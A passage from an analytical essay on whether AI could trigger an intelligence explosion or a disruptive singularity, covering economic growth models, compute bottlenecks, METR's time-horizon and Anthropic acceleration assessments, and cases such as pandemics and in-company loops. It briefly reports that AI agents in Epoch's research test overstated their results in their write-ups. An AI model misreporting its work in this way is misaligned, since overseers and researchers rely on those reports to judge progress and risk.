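Even if r starts above 1, the total gain depends on how long it stays there. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume this immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

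They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", and call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty.

In the middle of their range, most of the gain comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed for a year, it would bring eight years of software progress. They attribute half of all recent AI progress to software, so this amounts to four years of overall progress, which is more than three. With their median values, including the loss from working in parallel, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. A loop that barely accelerates could therefore produce several years of progress in one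 year.

An intelligence explosion also requires progress to become self-sustaining. METR (2026) introduces a paper by nine economists that works through simple models of AI speeding up AI research. Chan and colleagues, citing that paper, write that the productivity gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Two kinds of economic singularity

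In a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones ask whether AI could cause a singularity in the whole economy. They distinguish two types. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite on a definite date.

Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, and the economy spends a fifth of its output on more machines. If each machine produces a quarter of its own value in a year, the number of machines grows by 5 per cent a year. If technology also doubles each machine's output every 25 years, growth rises to 10 per cent after 25 years and 20 per cent after 50. This is Type I, because growth keeps rising but output never becomes infinite. If the machines also do the research, as in the loop that Davidson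 described in 2021, the result can be Type II, as it is in the software model with r above 1.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also explain why growth might never take off. Producing something usually requires many tasks, and being very good at one doesn't make up for being slow at another. As machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and accounts for a smaller share of spending, so further improvements to it matter less. Machines now do most of the work on farms in rich countries, for example, and food is cheap, so doubling farm productivity again would add little to national output. Growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. In their model, even if machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth may still be only exponential.

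The same reasoning applies to AI research. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the work instantly and the human researchers all move to the remaining 5 per cent. That work gets 20 times as much labour, so research speeds up by a factor of 20 at most. If AI does 99 per cent, the maximum is 100. The limit disappears only when AI can do everything, so the last few tasks have a disproportionate effect on how fast research can go.

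Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which an intelligence explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation of both hardware and software research advances quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks these will be or how much they will slow the rest.

### How short can each round be?

Ord has a different reason to doubt that AI could produce growth towards infinity. AI improves in rounds. One system helps to design, test and train a better one, which then begins the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, there can be no more than 52 in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for an unlimited number of rounds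 to fit into a finite period.

Equations like the one for S hide this condition because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord uses an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the series ends after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, computer speeds would be doubling once a month after about 46 months. Growth would no longer be hyperbolic, but speeds would still rise about 4,000-fold a year.

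Training currently seems to be the longest part of a round and can take three months or more for a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. Developers could also improve a model without retraining it. Davidson estimates that retraining would at most triple the time between full automation and strongly superhuman AI. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum, like the times for the other steps in the loop.

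He therefore finds it plausible that progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI shortened each round, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. The fast exponential phase would already be a problem for anyone who has to respond to it.

Ord also warns that infinity on a graph may mean very little. One way to measure an AI system is by how long it works, on average, before making a mistake. This measure would become infinite if the system improved only slightly, from nearly perfect to perfect, on a certain kind of task. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. A model with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable at the sort of computer work METR tests, but it might still be poor at other things.

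### Diminishing returns and the limits of intelligence

Thorstad's objection about research productivity draws on the history of Moore's law. By one leading estimate, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, because keeping up the same pace of improvement took far more effort. Thorstad expects AI researchers to run out of easy discoveries too.

But these figures are compatible with an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though they suspect these are too high because factories also improved through practice and larger scale. Returns can diminish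 a great deal and still leave r above 1. The objection is stronger for AI software, where the estimates of r start much closer to 1.

In the comments on Harris's summary, a defender of the paper writes that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that supporters of the singularity must provide evidence strong enough to overcome those doubts. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to believe in an intelligence explosion, but someone deciding whether to prepare for one needs less evidence.

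Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

How much this matters depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount each year multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by a constant factor. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The software model is partly free of this problem because it uses the number of AI researchers instead of their intelligence. Doubling efficiency doubles that number, however intelligent the researchers are. Ord points out that this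 makes it a model of a labour explosion rather than a true intelligence explosion.

Walsh's "fast thinking dog" illustrates why speed is not enough. A dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. Greater numbers may not be enough either, and Chan and colleagues accept that a huge crowd of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The dog comparison is a weaker objection to the model, which starts with AI that can already do everything a good human researcher does. Many copies of such a system would be more like a large laboratory.

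Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be the point at which machines take off. The r model assumes that AI can do AI research. Human-level ability matters in the model because people do that research now, not because human intelligence is special in general.

He also argues that intelligence may have limits and that these needn't be far above our own. More computing power can't solve a mathematically undecidable problem, and exponential improvement can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. This is true, but a machine could be far better than any person at designing software or pathogens without solving such problems.

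Some evidence also suggests that the limits are a long way off. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30. By early 2025, developers were using almost 100 times as many to train their largest models, which still couldn't match an expert at everything. Since the brain needs far fewer operations, better training methods must be possible. The estimate is very rough, though, and engineers may not be able to copy whatever makes the brain so efficient.

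In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, through slow and painful human work.

### Is there enough computing power for experiments?

The most active dispute is about the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers test their ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI systems and bought no more chips, each system would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each person had.

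Economists describe this with a formula in which the speed of research depends on L, the amount of thinking, and C, the computing power for experiments. If today's values of both are 1 and they have equal weight, then

speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily C and L can replace each other. When ρ is negative, each is of limited use without the other. In that case, if C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ falls toward zero and the speed can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

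| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 times on how much research could speed up if ρ is −0.2. With a limit like this, the loop can't accelerate forever, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research can go no faster. But at 30 times the speed, a year's worth of software progress would still take only 12 days. At a ρ of −1, research wouldn't speed up enough to count as an explosion. Forethought quotes Epoch as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how far thinking and experiments depend on each other. Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes a ρ of zero, the value on this scale most favourable to an explosion, at which the speed-up has no maximum.

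One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. C then rises along with L, and the limit rises too.

A software explosion can happen only if small experiments remain informative. Some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers may have to test them at close to full scale. With a fixed number of chips, a company can run only so many experiments of that size, however good its software is. According to Chan and colleagues, an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they don't, the limited data do not rule one out.

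There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would make progress about 40 per cent more slowly. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a thousandth of today's computing power would still work at about a fifth of today's speed, and a million of them would do a lot of research. But none of those researchers has had to work with so little computing power, and small experiments might miss ideas that change how models behave at large scale.

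Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a company could give similar teams very different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve. Companies already have much of the information that would help. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI developers to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because outsiders can't estimate r properly without those figures.

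## Evidence of acceleration in AI research and in the economy

Estimates of whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion rely mostly on data from before AI did much research. Since 2025, researchers have been able to look directly at whether AI is speeding up its own development inside a few companies and whether change is speeding up across society. An intelligence explosion requires only the first kind of acceleration, but a disruptive singularity must also affect institutions outside those companies, through either change in many fields at once or a single very dangerous capability.

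### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, by giving people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and timing the people. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

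A steady doubling time, however short, means exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. There is some sign that the doubling time is shortening, since it was about seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. But METR (2026) warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it couldn't directly compare growth in the old and new versions over the whole period. Some of the drop from seven months to 3.6 may come from the tasks.

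METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. At the current pace, that error would change the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Whether METR found abler people for the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be even steeper.

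*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection. To know whether AI is improving exponentially, we would need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI capability has no such scale. Task length can be measured in hours, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller step in capability than going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks. METR's figures show that models now finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, but they can't show how fast capability in general is growing.

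Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR has added some tasks without such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level.

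### From routine tasks to original research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks they were given from its own researchers' work that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

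The researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which makes the rise from 23 to 46 per cent harder to interpret. It understates the improvement if the researchers assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that the agents fail.

A research project consists of many such tasks, and an agent working alone has to complete all of them. At a 46 per cent success rate, the chance of completing five independent tasks is about 2 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent at March's rate. Doubling the success rate on single tasks therefore made an unaided five-task project about 32 times more likely to succeed, though success was still very unlikely. In practice, a person checks the work after each task and sends some of it back, so the agents save a lot of time without replacing the researcher.

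*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can come up with a new idea and make it work. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch asked models that had never seen the researchers' paper to find their own innovation that improved performance as much, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which matters because a company that uses AI researchers has to rely on their reports.

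Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human result. Their training data already included the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of originality. Any test of this kind soon stops being useful, because the next generation of models will probably be trained on text that contains the answer.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the findings, argues that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because they test only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

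These two studies are small. Epoch used one training method, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, and both tested models that their makers have since improved on. But their results agree with METR's and OpenAI's. Agents are good at the parts of research where they can quickly find out whether they have succeeded, but much weaker at choosing what to try and judging whether a result matters.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

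The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. The company's public account, *When AI builds itself*, relies partly on benchmarks. One of them, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful training for a researcher, but it doesn't require choosing a question or finding a new answer.

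In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster overall, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. This is below 2, as Anthropic said, but most readers of the public statement would have imagined a smaller number.

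METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main figure they could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

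The estimate is fragile. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It also depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Lewis's objection also applies, because steady progress would look like acceleration if the index stretched the upper part of the scale.

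METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions leave legislators to judge how urgent the matter is from METR's conclusions, without being able to check much of the evidence behind them.

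METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software, and their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

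If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, and only the labour increases, a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the required increase in labour at 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

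The match is weak support, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and previous research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Growth in the computing power used for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration, which would make AI's share smaller. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power for research. To make software progress 2.5 times faster through labour alone, a company would need about 5.3 times the labour. If it expanded both together, it would need only 2.5 times as much of each. A company whose researchers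 have more ideas to test therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips. With this included, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it saw. But compute for experiments may grow at a different rate from compute for training finished models, so this doesn't fully answer the criticism.

The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were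 low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside regulator would find it even harder to judge whether such a threshold has been crossed, since the company and its auditor can't agree even with access to private data.

### Why faster research isn't yet a closed loop

A closed loop would keep accelerating on its own, as in the models where r, the returns to research, is above 1. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson asks what the Anthropic findings show about each stage.

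Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour. He has raised his estimate of the second stage by less. A shortage of chips did not stop progress from doubling, which rules out the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, but a bottleneck could still appear later. He has changed his estimate of the third stage only slightly. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable.

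His conclusion about the second stage assumes that growth in computing power did not accelerate. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, the doubling is weaker evidence that they could manage without the extra chips.

Anthropic's loop still takes in new chips, money and staff from outside. The estimates of r assume a fixed stock of chips, and no leading company has tried working under that limit. A company could also double its pace once and stay there. After three years it would have made six years of progress at its old rate, but its pace in the third year would be no faster than in the first.

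More data may not settle whether AI research will accelerate or plateau. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts on each side start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can interpret the same new result as consistent with their own view. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

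A major result in mathematics is weaker evidence about the feedback loop in AI research than it may seem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), the company's AI, Claude, helped find it. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

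Few people would have expected this proof from AI even two years earlier, so it is strong evidence of a leap in ability. But it doesn't improve Claude's next version or reduce the work needed to build it. Mathematical results are also easier to check than ideas in AI research, because a computer can check a proof with little computation and without error, whereas a researcher has to train models to find out whether a new training method works. The proof would be evidence of a closed loop only if the same ability were making AI research faster, which is what METR was trying to measure at Anthropic.

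A disruptive singularity may not require a closed loop, however. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated again, and he adds that "we can't handle that." He doesn't argue for this in the post, but the earlier calculation about slow lawmaking supports him. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, an 18-month delay would cover ten doublings instead of five, which is growth by a factor of about 1,000 instead of 32.

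### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the whole economy. He started from the fact that computing had been getting rapidly cheaper for decades without making the economy grow faster. Whether cheaper computing eventually speeds up growth depends on how easily information can replace other things.

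One route to a singularity is through consumers, who would have to shift their spending towards the part of the economy that is improving fastest. Suppose the output of information goods grows by 20 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If people spend 5 per cent of their money on information goods, the economy grows by about 2 per cent a year. If they spend half, it grows by 10.5 per cent. For computing's share of spending to rise when its price halves, people have to buy more than twice as much of it. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, as food's has done.

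The other route to faster growth is through producers. If firms can easily replace workers with machines, they will do so as machines get cheaper, and growth will increasingly depend on how fast firms can add machines. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and the prices of capital goods should fall faster. Capital's share of national income should rise towards 100 per cent, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Wages should also grow faster, since each remaining worker would have more machines to work with.

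Nordhaus ran seven tests for an approaching singularity and concluded that one was not near. Five of the tests were evidence against it. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. In the other two, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century or more away if the trends continued.

Since then, the same two indicators have moved the most. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers' share of income in American business fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, down roughly nine points since 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. At that pace it would take most of a century to reach 20 per cent, so even this record low is consistent with Nordhaus's timetable. Globalisation and the market power of large companies may also explain part of the fall, and much of it happened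 before AI could do anyone's job.

Information technology's share of capital must be rising quickly, because companies are building data centres on an enormous scale. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman expects this to become one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. He estimates that it has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent so far, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. A rise of 0.3 per cent is about two months of growth if the economy normally grows by 2 per cent a year. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

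That contribution comes from constructing and equipping the buildings and would be the same if the computers inside were idle, so it reflects investors' hopes for AI more than AI's effects. Productivity is the better indicator of those effects, and Furman calls the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large". The result of Nordhaus's most important test has therefore not clearly changed.

### More ideas than scientists can test

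Economic growth could lag behind an acceleration in science, so scientists' own experience might give an earlier signal. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

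About 41 per cent of them also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 promising hypotheses a year and had the equipment to test 20. If AI helps it think of 30, it still tests only 20, and the backlog grows by 10 a year. The scientists feel much more productive, and they may test better hypotheses because they have more to choose from, but they produce the same number of results.

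The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, so METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too. Even if the figure is right, saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would raise output by about a fifth at most, and only if scientists spent all the saved time on equally productive work.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts published discoveries instead of relying on self-reports, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. By August, the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but the search for better solutions to optimisation problems had not accelerated dramatically. The count leaves out anything that AI companies have found but not published, and it ended before the autumn's run of mathematical proofs.

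The first two results fit the idea that AI speeds up work that is easy to check. An engineer can usually confirm a security flaw by exploiting it, and Lean can check a proof. The third result fits less well, because a new solution to an optimisation problem is also easy to compare with the old one. Perhaps many of the known solutions were already close to the best possible, leaving little room for faster progress. If so, for AI to speed up a field, the field needs room for improvement as well as results that are easy to check.

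### How far apart the two are

On METR's trend, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and on its central estimate Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one. The world economy has meanwhile kept growing at around 3 per cent a year. Executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun were mostly describing what they saw in AI research. Nobody can measure the gap between AI progress and economic growth exactly, because points on a capability index can't be converted into percentages of GDP, but there are several possible reasons for it.

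Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful AI is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and their designers often set the difficulty by comparison with older models instead of people. Hong and colleagues tried AI on work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge an employee's work. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong repeated the exercise with six newer models in November, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). An assistant that does two-thirds of a job saves less than two-thirds of the time, because someone has to find and fix the other third.

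Adoption also takes time. American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observes that "not much about the world changed" when computers became able to pass for people in conversation.

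AI companies are unusually well placed to avoid such delays. Their work is mostly software, their staff know the technology better than anyone, and they can use a model months before they release it. They also use far more computing power on their own AI than ordinary customers do, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. An acceleration driven by AI should therefore show up in these companies first. Most other businesses lack their data and budgets. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which few employers would pay for an ordinary office worker.

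GDP may also miss some of these changes. It assigns little or no value to a free or very cheap service, however useful people find it, and it doesn't count a mathematical proof at all.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the main reason, productivity growth should rise noticeably over the next few years, even if models stop improving. If the main reason is that AI does poorly at work that is hard to check, the gains should stay concentrated in fields such as software until models get better at judgement. Furman's figures are not yet enough to distinguish between the two.

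Under either explanation, AI's small effect on the economy offers little protection against a dangerous capability, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Discoveries of security flaws had already accelerated sharply by August 2026, while the effect on productivity was still too small for economists to agree that it existed.

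## Cases that separate the two accounts

Society could face a disruptive singularity without any AI that improves itself, and an intelligence explosion could begin while life outside the AI companies hardly changes. Four possible futures and one past upheaval show where the two ideas differ.

### Pandemics that thousands of people could start

Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, warned that within a decade tens of thousands of people might each be able to start a pandemic alone. His forecast relies on cheaper synthetic DNA, published laboratory methods and scientists' habit of sharing virus genomes, and doesn't involve advanced AI. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble a virus.

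In 2022, nobody had credibly identified a virus that would cause a new pandemic, but one agency's researchers were looking for such viruses in animals and intended to publish the genomes, ranked by threat. Publication could raise the number of people able to start a pandemic from none to thousands almost immediately, even if virology as a whole had advanced steadily. Vaccines would take months at best, and an attacker could release several viruses at once.

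Very few people would want to carry out a biological attack, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist running its biological weapons programme in the 1990s. Suppose 30,000 people have access to the means, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using them in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one attack is then about 26 per cent a year. If access fell a hundredfold, the chance would be 0.3 per cent. Esvelt thinks secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access by more than a hundredfold.

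He also proposes a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, routine sequencing to detect new outbreaks, better protective equipment for essential workers, and lights that kill germs in the air. He thinks all this would cost a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets, and that the catastrophe is neither inevitable nor especially likely.

If he is right that good defences are within reach, this case fits the working definition of a disruptive singularity, because the danger comes from the weapon arriving before the defence. If no defence could ever work, speed would not be the real problem. AI might increase the danger by helping less skilled people, but even a model that never improved itself could do that.

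### A fast loop inside one company

AI companies can use their most advanced models before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if such a model took over much of a company's AI research. The paper starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. In its example, AI raises this to nine times, so a year's progress takes six months. The paper calls this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling it would make algorithms 27 times more efficient each year and cut the time to four months.

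That speed-up would become an intelligence explosion only if each better AI system also shortened the next round, as in the models where r is above 1.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Selling access would help competitors and use up chips the company needs for its own research, but companies have to show their investors revenue. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

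Outside these companies, many firms use AI but few report large effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

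AI adoption is growing, but unevenly. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts official survey data up to early October 2026. About 41 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from around 30 per cent in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the figure was between 21 and 24 per cent.

Still, a model can affect people who have no access to it. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They had planned to take several years to move their own systems to newer cryptography, and now aim to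 finish in the first half of 2027. Their warning gave defenders time to act, but a company that wanted to hide its progress might have given no warning.

Whether a fast loop inside one company would count as a disruptive singularity depends on which institutions matter. Schools, courts and most employers might carry on as before, but the officials responsible for overseeing the company could already be dangerously far behind. The working definition doesn't require the public to notice.

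### Fast change that institutions can handle

On the timetable of the compressed century in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and 30 newly independent countries would write constitutions within a year. Even change this fast would not be a disruptive singularity if courts, parliaments and safety agencies managed it without a great increase in risk.

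A period of rapid but well-governed technological change could still be a technological singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden identifies a singularity by acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and good government removes none of these. But if planners had foreseen most of the changes, "rapid progress" would describe them better, since a singularity is supposed to go against people's expectations.

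*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests a different test. If labour markets, education and law adapt within years, AI belongs to the ordinary history of technology and is not a singularity. Under this test, whether AI counts as a singularity depends on how well society copes. That suits a disruptive singularity but not Vinge's idea, because a world with superhuman minds would still be a new kind of world even if its courts worked well.

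*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Suppose inspectors can check every new AI system today, but the number of new systems doubles each year while the inspectors' capacity grows by half. After four years, their capacity has grown fivefold, but they can check less than a third of the new systems.

Governments might close that gap by letting AI carry out inspections and eventually write the rules. Institutions would then keep up with technology, but people might have little influence over what the institutions did.

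### Losing influence slowly

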